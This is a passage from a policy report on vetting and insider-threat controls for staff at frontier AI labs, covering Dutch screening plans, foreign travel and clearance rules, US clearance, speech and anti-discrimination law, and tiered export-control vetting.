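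Rianne Letschert, a later education minister, told parliament on June 11, 2026, that this broad version wasn't feasible. Her letter, *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), explains that officials had not found a way to define the sensitive work narrowly enough. Few people could judge whether research was dangerous, and they were spread across many organisations. Universities would also have had to publish which departments needed screening, which would have shown foreign intelligence services where to look.

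Screening by nationality caused a separate problem. The governing parties had agreed to screen only researchers and doctoral students from outside the European Union. Legal advice had already established that this restriction wouldn't survive a court challenge, partly because the government had concluded in its own threat assessments that people of any nationality could pose a risk. The government could defend screening everyone in a sensitive field, but it couldn't find a practical way to do it.

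By November Letschert was studying a smaller scheme that would cover fewer technologies and might exclude students, and she hoped to report to parliament in spring 2027, according to Vox magazine's *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026). She was also considering whether to make universities run their own access policies. That may not work well either, because RAND Europe found that universities don't know enough to screen people by themselves, as Bergshoeff (2026) reports in *Kennisveiligheid*.

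A parallel plan would have covered companies, including those developing AI, but the cabinet dropped it in May 2026, according to Punt.'s *Geen screening kennisveiligheid voor bedrijfsleven, besluit kabinet* (2026). The economics ministry had estimated that the plan would cover between 1,750 and 3,190 companies and tens of thousands of employees. At an average of just over €1,500 each, the checks would have cost tens of millions of euros. The ministry accepted that a government agency could assess people better than a commercial firm but judged the extra benefit too small for the cost.

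These objections are weaker for frontier AI. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and a law could identify them by their research spending, as S. 5601 does. At the Dutch price, checking all 5,000 technical staff at the hypothetical company discussed earlier would cost about €7.5 million, which the company could easily afford, although a Dutch check is much lighter than a Top Secret investigation. The ministry expected a narrower target group to remove some of the difficulties.

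Someone would still have to decide which employees know something worth protecting. The ministry wanted companies to identify their sensitive knowledge and separate it from the rest before anyone vetted staff, because screening achieves little if the files are badly protected. OpenAI's shared code repository is the kind of arrangement the ministry wanted companies to avoid.

### Triggers, duties and penalties

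The table compares the main rule in each country. The Dutch row describes the 2025 draft, which never became law.

| Country | Trigger | Duty | Duration | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Government-funded work on a listed technology | Get approval before entering or passing through mainland China | During the work and for three years afterwards | Fine of NT$2–10 million |
| South Korea | Knowledge of a listed technology, and designation at the employer's request | Keep to contract terms on foreign jobs; employer may obtain border records | Set by the contract | Depends on the contract; the Act separately bans leaking the technology |
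| Britain | A job that needs classified access | Pass vetting and report personal changes | While the clearance lasts | Loss of clearance |
| France | Access to a restricted zone | Pass a government check first | While access lasts | Prison or a fine for unauthorised entry |
| Netherlands (draft) | New research post or master's place in a sensitive field | Pass a government check first | Check before access | No access |

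Only the Taiwanese rule requires approval for a private trip, and it applies to one destination. None of the five rules depends mainly on nationality, although Australia's visa checks and Britain's university screening apply to foreigners.

There is very little evidence on the effects of these controls. The economics ministry's comparison describes what ten governments do, but it doesn't report the number of refusals, any leak that a check prevented, or any change in hiring. Dutch universities warned that screening would put off foreign talent, but the proposed law never took effect. Letschert told Punt. that the threat of the law had probably helped to make universities take security seriously. If she is right, the plan did some good without anyone being screened, but she had just shelved it as minister and had reason to look for benefits.

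### Companies with few foreign staff

Even good results from Taiwan or South Korea would be hard to apply to American labs, because Taiwanese and Korean companies employ mostly local people. Foreigners make up 3.8% of the Korean labour market, according to the economics ministry, and most of them work in sectors such as farming and hospitality, so skilled migrants are a very small fraction of the workforce. By contrast, in MacroPolo's 2022 figures, 38% of leading AI researchers at US institutions had a first degree from China alone.

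The same travel rule therefore affects different numbers of people at different companies. Suppose a company in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, and a company in San Francisco each have 1,000 engineers who need permission to visit China. If 2% of the engineers in Hsinchu and 20% of those in San Francisco have a parent or spouse in China, 20 people at the first company and 200 at the second need permission to see close family. These shares are invented, but with a gap like this the San Francisco company could lose many more engineers even if individuals in both places reacted the same way.

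Staff at American AI labs probably wouldn't react to travel rules in the same way as Taiwanese engineers. An engineer who grew up in Taiwan, has parents nearby and works mainly in Chinese gives up a lot by moving abroad to escape a travel rule. A Chinese or Indian engineer in San Francisco has already moved abroad once for work, and may have friends at labs in London or Toronto. If Taiwanese companies kept nearly all their staff after 2023, that would be weak evidence that American labs would too.

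Local workforces are also easier to vet, because the government already holds school, tax and police records on most of the people it would check. Taiwan's rule is meant to help the government keep track of its own citizens, because Chinese companies can recruit Taiwanese engineers who share their language. In the American debate, by contrast, Senator Banks and others worry mainly about foreigners who already work at the companies.

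### One company in San Francisco, London and Paris

Several frontier AI companies have researchers in more than one allied country, and each government can vet only under its own rules. Suppose a company has 600 researchers in San Francisco, 300 in London and 100 in Paris, all using the same code repository. The US government requires clearances for the San Francisco staff, the British government requires Security Check clearance for the London staff, and the French government designates the Paris office a restricted zone.

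Three Chinese citizens who studied together could face different rules in the San Francisco, London and Paris offices, even if each has six years' residence. The one in San Francisco has a green card but can't apply for a clearance. The one in London can apply, though officials may well refuse her. The one in Paris can work in the zone if the ministry's opinion is favourable. If the Paris employee gets access to the repository, the American rule will have kept out only the one in San Francisco.

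Letschert similarly writes that in partnerships between Dutch universities and companies, screening has little use if officials have checked only some of the people who can reach the sensitive technology. If everyone poses the same risk at the start and vetting halves the risk from each person it covers, vetting all 1,000 researchers halves the company's total risk, while vetting only the 600 in San Francisco reduces it by 30%.

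The company could apply the strictest rule everywhere, but requiring US citizenship would exclude nearly all its British and French researchers. It could split the repository so that staff in each office see only that office's projects. This would protect the code better, but researchers who joined to work with colleagues in other offices might find the job less attractive.

Allied governments could also accept one another's clearance decisions. They already vouch for cleared people in some cases, usually for a particular visit or classified contract, and could agree on something similar for AI companies. This would work best for American, British and French citizens working in their own countries. It would help a Chinese researcher in London less, because American officials would have to trust a British decision about someone who couldn't apply under American rules.

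Without such an agreement, a British engineer with Security Check clearance loses her access if she transfers to San Francisco, because she isn't American. An Indian engineer excluded by the American rule might transfer to London and get access there after five years. The company would keep a good engineer, but American officials would have less oversight of her than before. If many people moved for this reason, the strict American rule would mostly shift sensitive work to London.

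Travel rules would be easier to align, because the company could ask all 1,000 researchers to report trips to its own security team. The governments would still receive different information. If the same person, posing as a recruiter, approached one researcher from each office during the Lunar New Year, a cleared researcher in San Francisco would have to report a suspicious approach to the US government. The London researcher's report might go to her sponsoring department, while the access check for the French zone would not require a report at all. Unless the governments shared what they received, only the company's security team could connect the three approaches.

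## What the law allows governments and employers to demand

Most of the legal basis for an American version of these rules doesn't exist yet. No current law allows officials to require a clearance for every engineer who trains models at a private company. Congress could probably pass such a law, although people could challenge parts of it in court. A lab that turned away foreign staff on its own initiative to get the same result would probably break the law.

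### Extending clearances to private research

Executive Order 12968 allows an agency to clear someone only if she has a demonstrated, foreseeable need for classified information. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. A training method that an engineer develops at her company's expense meets none of these conditions, no matter how useful it would be to China. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the government to keep private inventions secret, but it works mainly through patent applications, and AI companies often protect training methods by not publishing them.

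Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks of AI regulation, found no standing authority to classify AI research. The major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to power plants in 2022, requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it regulates a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher also doubt that the Defense Production Act of 1950 would provide that authority, since Congress designed it to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict research. Both favour tougher regulation and work for organisations concerned with AI risk, so they had little reason to understate the government's existing powers.

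Congress could copy the Atomic Energy Acts and make certain kinds of AI research secret from the moment someone produces it. Existing clearance rules would then cover everyone who worked on that research. Defining the research would be hard. A statute can describe the design of a nuclear weapon without covering most of physics, but the methods for training a frontier model are similar, and sometimes identical, to those that graduate students learn in class. Congress could also require vetting without making anything secret, as it did for pathogen research.

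Even with a new statute, an agency might take a long time to start. To have lab staff fill in a standard form about trips abroad, it would probably need White House approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which covers identical questions put to ten or more people. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, but the stages they list add up to 268, including the final review. Congress could write exemptions into the statute, and agencies can sometimes skip public consultation on security rules. After September 11, a federal appeals court accepted aviation officials' decision to skip it for rules on revoking the licences of pilots they considered security risks.

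Contracts would be quicker, because the Pentagon can refuse to buy from a company that rejects its terms. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*, a divided appeals panel ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's Claude models from its supply chain. The ruling suggests that courts will give the department wide discretion, though it doesn't settle what the Pentagon may demand of a supplier's staff. The government has less discretion outside the work it pays for. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that officials couldn't use a grant to control what the recipient said outside the funded programme. A citizenship rule for engineers on a classified project would be easier to defend than a rule on what the company's other researchers may publish.

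In *Written Testimony* to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Lyons (2026) proposed that Congress require counterintelligence assessments and foreign-influence checks for every federal contractor and grant recipient. Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities resist economic espionage. He also recommended a tax credit for protective measures, including foreign-travel policies. Most research universities receive federal grants, so the requirement would extend far beyond AI, but it would not cover an AI lab that took no federal money.

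### Free speech and private travel

If officials classified AI research and stopped a company from publishing it, courts would treat this as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, and presume it unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take from that case the test that the government can block publication only if it threatens direct, immediate and irreparable damage, wording that comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion. A district judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Mark and Scher thought in 2025 that AI research would be harder to suppress, because the government had direct evidence of what a nuclear bomb could do and nothing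 comparable for AI.

They also expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech, because engineers read and discuss them, but not to protect model weights, which only instruct a machine. Their main precedent is a 1990s case in which judges treated a mathematician's encryption code as speech, though the appeals ruling isn't binding. This distinction complicates Aschenbrenner's argument for clearances, which he wanted largely to protect training methods, because the government would have more trouble suppressing those methods than weights.

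A vetting rule would be easier to defend than a restriction on publishing, but it could still fail if it excluded people for their associations. In *United States v. Robel* (1967), which involved a machinist at a private shipyard, the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred members of the Communist Party from working at defence facilities. A law that barred an engineer from a private lab because she belonged to a Chinese alumni association would face the same objection.

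The leading travel cases are about passports. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the State Department had refused the artist Rockwell Kent a passport over alleged communist ties. The Supreme Court held that the freedom to travel is part of the liberty that the Fifth Amendment protects, and that Congress had not authorised a refusal on those grounds. In 1965 the Court upheld restrictions on travel to Cuba that applied to Americans regardless of their politics. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), it allowed the State Department to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad, because the freedom to travel abroad can be limited for national security.

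Congress could therefore probably require people with especially sensitive knowledge to get permission before traveling to China, if it said so clearly. But none of these cases involved a researcher visiting a sick parent, and a court might be less willing to uphold a rule with no exception for emergencies.

Passport controls wouldn't affect foreign citizens, who travel on their own countries' passports. Immigration regulations do allow officials to stop a foreigner from leaving if they believe she is likely to disclose national defence information, much as they stopped Qian Xuesen in the 1950s. SEAD 3 avoids most of these problems because people accept its travel rules in return for access, which they can give up. The government couldn't defend a rule this way if it still applied after someone resigned.

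### Challenging a refusal

Courts review clearance refusals very little, mainly because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base that refitted nuclear-armed submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance over criminal convictions, two of which he hadn't disclosed, and past drinking problems. It then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. The Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedure, but not whether it had judged him correctly. The justices wrote that nobody has a "right" to a clearance and that officials may refuse one for reasons unrelated to conduct, such as close relatives in a hostile country.

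Fisher (2009) pointed out in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a Law Library of Congress report, that *Egan* was originally about what Congress had intended in a statute. Lower courts have since applied it much more widely. Singh criticises one result, *Lee v. Garland* (2024), in *National Security or Nothing to See?* Jason Lee, an FBI agent of Chinese heritage, lost his clearance after failing a polygraph and alleged discrimination and retaliation for whistleblowing. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to consider even his constitutional claims. Singh argues that judges can examine an official's motive without second-guessing the risk assessment, as the Supreme Court seemed to accept in 1988 when it let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims.

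Judges have been more willing to review blanket policies. When President Trump ordered agencies in 2025 to suspend the clearances of everyone at certain law firms, one judge held that *Lee* did not prevent her from reviewing a publicly announced general policy. That December, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) also blocked the government from summarily revoking the lawyer Mark Zaid's clearance to punish him for representing its opponents. The administration replied that courts cannot review a revocation, whatever the reason for it, including race or religion (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). If the courts accept this, a policy of refusing everyone with family in China could be as hard to challenge as a single refusal.

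Contractors' employees get a hearing within the Defense Department, partly because of *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). In that case, the Supreme Court found that the department had no clear authority to revoke an engineer's clearance based on statements from witnesses he couldn't question. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which allows contractors' employees to cross-examine most witnesses against them. After the department's appeal board decides a case, a court may check whether officials followed their own rules, but it will rarely do more.

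Suing the employer may not help either. National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* describes the case of Dana Johnson, who alleged that the defence contractor Raytheon had monitored, reported and fired him for raising concerns. In 2024 an appeals court held that it couldn't review those claims without questioning the Navy's findings that he had committed security violations. But in 2026 the appeals court that covers California let a security officer sue a nuclear contractor for disability discrimination, because the contractor had judged his physical fitness rather than whether he could keep secrets.

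A lab's own decision about access to a commercial model involves no classified information, so *Egan* probably wouldn't protect it. The outcome is less clear if an agency vets the lab's staff under NSPM-11 and advises against someone. Courts look at what an assessment does rather than what an agency calls it, so a judge might treat the advice as a security judgment. *Egan* might still not apply, because it rests on the President's power to protect the government's secrets, and the model's weights belong to the company.

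### Companies acting alone

The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from rejecting or firing people because of their citizenship status. It protects citizens, refugees, asylees and many permanent residents, but not people on work visas. Permanent residents lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, so a long-time green card holder may have less protection than a recent one. An employer can restrict a job to citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

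Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by national origin in hiring, assignments and promotions, and it also protects people on visas. It doesn't ban citizenship requirements themselves, but an employer can't use one as a cover for excluding people of Chinese origin. Its security exception applies when a statute or executive order imposes a national security requirement on a job and the person hasn't met it, so a security chief's belief that Chinese staff are risky doesn't qualify. California labs also have to consider Section 1981, a civil rights law from just after the Civil War. In a 2024 case against Meta, the federal appeals court that covers California read it as banning citizenship discrimination in hiring.

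The Justice Department has pursued companies over how they tried to obey export law. In April 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the department's claims about its export-control screening. The department said GM had required newly hired permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport, although export law treats them like citizens. It said GM had also combined its export check with the check on whether new staff could legally work. Employers can still ask about citizenship for export purposes, but they should keep this separate from the work-eligibility check. Later that year the department sued SpaceX for turning away refugees and asylees on a mistaken reading of export law. It dropped the case in February 2025, so enforcement depends partly on who is in office.

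An employer has more freedom to ask about travel. None of these laws stops a company from requiring everyone with access to model weights to report trips abroad. Requiring only Chinese-born staff to report would be national-origin discrimination. A rule that covered only trips to China would look neutral but mostly affect people with family there, so the company would need a good business reason for it. California's constitutional right to privacy also binds private employers. A court would weigh the intrusion against the company's reasons, so asking for dates and a destination is much easier to justify than asking for the names of school friends.

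### Seeing and correcting a background report

Many American frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act covers background reports on a person's character, reputation or way of life. An employer that pays an outside firm for such a report must tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the person request a copy. Lyons complained that the act in effect prevents counterintelligence checks, because a company shouldn't share the results with the candidate. A copy might reveal, for example, that investigators have identified a recruiter as a foreign intelligence officer. Lyons wants Congress to override the act and give technology companies federal authority to check employees for foreign influence.

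California's act doesn't prevent a company from running a background check, as long as the company is open about it. The act also exempts investigations of suspected misconduct from its advance-notice rules, so a company that suspects an engineer of stealing files needn't warn her that it has hired an investigator. Even if California's act were overridden, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act would still generally require an employer to give a candidate a copy of a background report before rejecting her because of it. Only federal agencies can use the federal act's exception for national security investigations.

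The candidate has a strong interest in seeing the report. Suppose her name is Zhang Wei, one of the most common names in China, and the investigator finds a Zhang Wei who worked at a military university in Harbin. If she sees the report, she can show that she was in Michigan at the time, and the reporting firm has to investigate the dispute. Otherwise the company rejects her because of someone else's record and never learns of the mistake.

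Just Security suggests a narrower override that would cover only the procedural duties, and only for defined sensitive jobs. It also suggests that under NSPM-11 the government could keep the sensitive material to itself and send the lab only a recommendation about access. This would protect the government's sources, but the candidate could have fewer rights than someone refused a clearance, who gets a statement of reasons and a hearing. Giving the candidate an unclassified summary and a chance to reply would reduce the problem.

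### A permanent resident refused access to weights

Suppose a San Francisco lab has an opening on the team that runs its most capable model. A Chinese engineer who got her green card two years ago applies. She is well qualified, but the lab rejects her because everyone on the team can open the model weights.

If no contract or export rule restricts the job, a lab that rejects an applicant because she isn't a citizen probably violates both the Immigration and Nationality Act and Section 1981. If the lab would have hired a Canadian with a green card, the real reason looks like her national origin, and she has a claim under Title VII. The lab could lawfully reject her for something specific that it would hold against any applicant, such as hiding a paid post at a foreign university.

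If she already works at the lab and only loses her access, the Immigration and Nationality Act probably won't help her, because its ban on citizenship discrimination covers hiring and dismissal but not assignments. She could still use the other two laws.

If a lab has a Pentagon contract under which only US citizens may handle a model's weights, it can refuse a non-citizen, provided it also refuses non-citizens of other nationalities. If the clause covers only a copy of the model on a classified network, the lab can't use it to keep non-citizens away from the commercial version. As reported, S. 5601 wouldn't give the lab this defence, because a duty to report vetting policies doesn't require a company to exclude anyone.

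Finally, suppose there is no such contract, but the Commerce Department requires a licence before any "foreign person" can have access to the weights. The engineer isn't a foreign person, so the rule gives the lab no reason to reject her. For a Chinese colleague on a work visa, however, the lab would have to apply for a licence and keep that colleague away from the weights until officials decided. According to Just Security, the existing licence exceptions for partner countries have no equivalent for Chinese nationals, and under the stricter rules for military technology the government's policy is to refuse them licences.

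If the order covered "any foreign national", as the June 2026 letter may have done, the lab could lawfully keep the permanent resident out, but a careful lab would first ask the Commerce Department whom the order was meant to cover.

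## Vetting scaled to what each employee can reach

A lab could avoid some of these legal problems by basing its vetting on the job rather than the person, with light checks for most employees and thorough investigations for the few who could copy a model or switch off its safeguards. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel proposed a detailed version of this in a July 2026 Just Security article, published a week after Anthropic's foreign staff got their access back. They wanted labs to use procedures that aerospace and chip companies have followed for decades under export law, so that foreign researchers could keep working.

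### Control plans for models that generate secrets

Their main tool is the technology control plan. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of technology with both civil and military uses. According to its *Deemed Export FAQs*, BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. At a chip company, this might mean a locked room for a controlled process, a list of the people whose badges open it, and a yearly audit of the list.

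A chip company can log who opens its files of controlled drawings, but an AI model can produce controlled information that wasn't in any file until someone asked for it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on public models from four leading US developers. In at least one category of military equipment, every model produced information that would probably fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's arms-export rules. The testers asked plain questions and didn't try to get around safeguards. They didn't build anything to check the answers, so the models may have been wrong. A lab's internal models are often more capable than its public ones and may have fewer safeguards.

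Khawam and Schnabel therefore want labs to log staff prompts to internal models and the responses. If a German engineer's question about antennas produced a controlled radar design, the company could find the exchange, work out whether it had broken the law, and report itself if so. The log might also reveal an employee who keeps asking about projects she doesn't work on. But if 5,000 employees each asked 50 questions a day, the log would grow by 250,000 entries daily, so software would have to choose which ones a person reads.

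### Contacts instead of nationality

Khawam and Schnabel borrow their screening test from ITAR section 126.18. The State Department wrote it for foreign companies that receive unclassified American defence technology and employ people from other countries. Earlier rules had required these companies to consider employees' nationality and birthplace, which many said was a heavy burden and conflicted with human rights law at home.

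Since 2011 such a company has been able to rely on its own government's clearances or screen employees for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* lists these contacts, including regular travel to such a country, a home or business relationships there, pay from there, continued allegiance to it, and recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals. Nationality alone does not disqualify an employee, but one with substantive contacts in certain countries, including China, "shall be presumed to raise a risk of diversion" unless the State Department decides otherwise.

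On a literal reading, a researcher who phones her mother in Shanghai every Sunday has continuing contact with a Chinese national. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) addressed such contact. The department did not intend to refuse access over family contact that posed no risk of diversion, although relatives in government would attract more scrutiny. A trip to a restricted country wouldn't automatically disqualify an employee either. She had to disclose her travel fully, and the company would then judge the risk case by case.

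*Frequently Asked Questions*, from the department's arms-export office (DDTC), called the test a "discretionary standard" and confirmed that only staff who needed the controlled material had to take it. Companies that used to check passports now had to assess employees' private ties, and Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011) warned of "extraordinary new compliance requirements".

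One commenter wanted to keep the nationality standard and cited Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia, engineers whom American courts had convicted in cases involving military technology and China. The State Department replied that all three were naturalised US citizens, so the change would not have affected their cases, and that all three would have failed the contacts test anyway. The second claim is easier to make after a trial has exposed someone's contacts. Still, Gowadia's case supports asking about conduct, because he came from India and a check for Chinese birth or Chinese relatives would have missed him.

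### Three levels of checks

Khawam and Schnabel would match the depth of vetting to the harm an employee's access could cause:

| Level | Who | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Most staff | Immigration status, and a search of the government's lists of restricted people and organisations |
| Contacts review | Staff who query unreleased models or test them for weapons or cyber risks | Substantive contacts with restricted countries |
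| Full vetting | The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, factors adapted from SEAD 4, and continuous vetting |

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard also sets stricter checks for employees with more access. A lab can run the basic checks itself, but full vetting would work better with the government help that NSPM-11 offers.

Khawam and Schnabel write mainly about foreign persons because deemed-export law covers only them. A lab that gave the two deeper checks only to foreign persons would skip a citizen like Chenguang Gong, who stole the missile-detection files. It would also struggle to explain why an engineer on a visa must describe her bank accounts when an American with the same access need not. To protect against insiders as well as export violations, a lab would do better to apply the same level of vetting to everyone in the same job.

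### When the employee still needs a licence

Vetting an employee doesn't replace the export licence a company may need before releasing controlled technology to a foreign person. Whether the company needs one depends on the technology and on where the employee most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. BIS gives the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain, whom it treats as British. By the same logic, a researcher from Wuhan who became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The hard cases are therefore people whose most recent citizenship or permanent residence is Chinese, such as a doctoral graduate who came straight from Beijing to California.

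BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) allow only one person per application. The company submits the employee's passport, visa, work permit and résumé, along with a job description and the company's control plan. The résumé must cover the employee's birthplace, schools, jobs, research and any military service, and explain every gap. BIS's policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the license conditions, which normally include a yearly report on the employee's job and immigration status.

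The policy of refusing ITAR licences to Chinese nationals is harder for an AI lab to work around than for a missile factory. The lab can't always know before a test whether the model's answer will fall under the Commerce Department's rules or the ITAR, so a Commerce licence might not cover what the employee sees.

Khawam and Schnabel would keep some employees out of work designed to get weapons-related answers from a model, such as certain biological tests, but let them use models in general. This would narrow the nationality rule to a small area of work but not remove it. A Chinese specialist in biological risks could not do the work she trained for, even with a clean record.

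### What the companies do already

Much of what the public knows about security inside AI companies comes from a few widely repeated newspaper investigations. The accounts of OpenAI's fingerprint readers, for example, come from a Financial Times report of July 2025. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reproduces the opening of that report, which cites people close to the company on "enhanced vetting of staff" but doesn't describe the vetting.

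According to *OpenAI is ramping up security*, The Decoder's summary of the same report, OpenAI uses "information tenting" to limit employees to the projects they have permission for. While the company was developing its o1 model under the code name Strawberry, staff could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. Internal systems stay offline unless someone approves a connection. Wilkins, who summarizes the same report in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, adds that fingerprint checks control entry around the offices.

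The tents evidently left gaps, because OpenAI's shared code repository still exposed details of many projects when Reuters investigated in November 2026. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a copy of the Reuters report, notes that the repository's complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. One of Reuters' sources said that a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026.

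Google and OpenAI had also stepped up vetting of employees and applicants by June 2024, according to another Financial Times report, summarised in Saxena's *Google, OpenAI Scrutinise Staff Amid Fear of China Spying*. Early that year, OpenAI was advertising for an investigator who could detect insider threats by combining data from several sources, MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside* reported.

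OpenAI's counterintelligence training includes a story about a parent at a San Francisco playground who chats with an employee about work and turns out to be a spy. The Wall Street Journal described the sessions in October 2026, in an article that Mint republished as *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. The company tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards. It also warns them about agents who offer sex or romance. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

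Former intelligence officers now advise the labs or work for them. *Help wanted*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, lists a former NSA director on OpenAI's board and a former deputy director of the CIA on Anthropic's advisory council. Most counterintelligence jobs at AI companies pay $200,000 to about $500,000. A recruiter told Reuters that even a well-staffed security team has no veto over an executive's private life, as Nvidia had just learned.

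None of these reports mentions a requirement that employees tell the company about private trips abroad, and there is no public evidence that any frontier AI company has one. The closest documented rules are Google's, which became public in the Ding case and covered remote work from abroad and network access in China. A lab could easily have a stricter rule in an internal handbook, or hand out blank laptops for travel, without outsiders knowing.

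### The 5,000-person company in three levels

Suppose that 4,300 of the 5,000 technical staff at the earlier hypothetical company need only basic checks, 600 need a contacts review and 100 need full vetting. On average each employee makes 1.5 private trips abroad a year and forms one new foreign tie close enough to report under SEAD 3.

The 100 fully vetted staff report all of these. The 600 in the contacts review report only trips to restricted countries and the kinds of contact on the ITAR list, which come to 0.3 trips and 0.25 contacts per person a year. All these numbers are illustrative. The table compares the result with clearing every eligible employee (2,619 people in the earlier example) and with making all 5,000 employees report as if they were cleared.

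| Scheme | People who report | Trips reported a year | New contacts reported a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearances for all eligible staff | 2,619 | About 3,930 | About 2,620 |
| Clearance-style reporting by everyone | 5,000 | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| Three levels | 700 | 330 | 250 |

Under the three levels, staff file 580 reports a year, compared with 12,500 if everyone reports. Officers with enough time to spend half an hour on each of the 12,500 could spend almost 11 hours on each of the 580.

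The larger difference is in who could keep working. Clearances would shut out all 2,000 non-citizens. Suppose 300 of the 1,200 visa holders are Chinese and every nationality is split among the three levels in the same proportions. Then 168 visa holders work in the upper two levels, 42 of them Chinese. Under scaled vetting, the company might need a licence for some of the 168 and might have to move some of the 42 to other work. The other 258 Chinese visa holders could visit their parents without telling anyone at work.

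### Training methods and job changes

These numbers apply only if the dangerous knowledge is limited to 700 people. That is realistic for weights but not for the most important training methods, which Aschenbrenner thought thousands of people could access. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, said in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that a rival can reuse stolen AI code quickly, whereas a thief with stolen chip designs still needs a factory.

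If the company moved everyone who knew an important method into the contacts review, the group under review might grow from 600 to 2,000. On the same assumptions, the company would receive 1,350 reports a year, still about a ninth of the total under a universal scheme. But 42% of its technical staff would have to answer questions about their foreign ties, which starts to resemble the universal scheme it wanted to avoid.

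Scaled vetting might also have missed the known cases. Ding built data-centre software and Alfozan worked on products, so a lab could easily have given both men only the basic check, and a search of government lists would probably have found nothing on either. Logs and access limits would have to cover staff who get only the basic check too.

Employees also change roles quickly. An engineer might work on a consumer app in March, help debug a training run in April and accidentally keep her new permissions afterward. Stony Brook University's *Technology Control Plans* describes an office that reviews changes which might affect an existing plan, but a lab's teams probably change much faster than a university's.

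How much this matters depends on the speed of the review. If 30% of the 700 sensitive posts change hands in a year, the company has 210 people to review, or about four a week. If each review takes three weeks, about 12 people are waiting at any time. If it takes eight months, as it does for a Top Secret clearance, 140 are waiting, and managers will be tempted to let them start before their reviews finish. Permissions that expire every few weeks unless a manager renews them would end access for people who have left these posts.

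### When contacts stand in for ethnicity

A contacts test can bring back the discrimination it was supposed to avoid. One security analyst told the Financial Times in 2024 that keeping ties to certain countries could leave a person open to exploitation, even if they wished the company no harm. That is true of someone whose parents could be threatened by officials. But a screening rule based on such ties would flag most recent immigrants from those countries. Design & Reuse noted concerns in 2025 that the focus on foreign spying was feeding xenophobia in the industry.

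Contact with "nationals" is the weakest item on the ITAR list for an AI lab. An engineer from Ohio who has lunch every day with a colleague from Chengdu is in continuing contact with a Chinese national. No security team would flag half the company for this, so reviewers have to decide which contacts count. If they count a Chinese-born engineer's calls home but ignore the Ohioan's lunches, they are in effect screening by ethnicity. The ITAR rule would be no defence to a discrimination claim, since it was written for foreign companies abroad and doesn't require an American lab to screen anyone.

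A lab could limit its questions to money, outside work and dealings with foreign officials, and ask the same ones of everyone with the same level of access. Ding would then have had to disclose his Chinese companies, and Alfozan his talks with the Saudi royal, but nobody would have to report a phone call to their mother. The lab could also compare refusal rates by national origin to check whether its reviewers treat people alike. The narrower test would be worse at identifying employees whose relatives might be threatened, so the lab would depend on employees to report threats. They are more likely to do so if the lab promises that they won't lose their jobs over a threat.

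### Slower research

Limiting access can slow research, even if no employee has to answer questions about their family. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, both to attract staff and because breakthroughs often come from sharing ideas. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. If the person who could fix a failing training run isn't allowed to know that it exists, the company may waste weeks of expensive computing.

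Nobody has published a measure of how much compartments slow AI research, so it's hard to say whether they are a greater burden than vetting. But they do spread the burden more evenly. A closed project frustrates an engineer from Ohio as much as one from Shanghai, whereas travel reporting mostly affects people with family abroad. A lab could also close off only the projects where a leak would do the most harm, as OpenAI did with o1, and leave ordinary engineering open.

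### Making theft take two people

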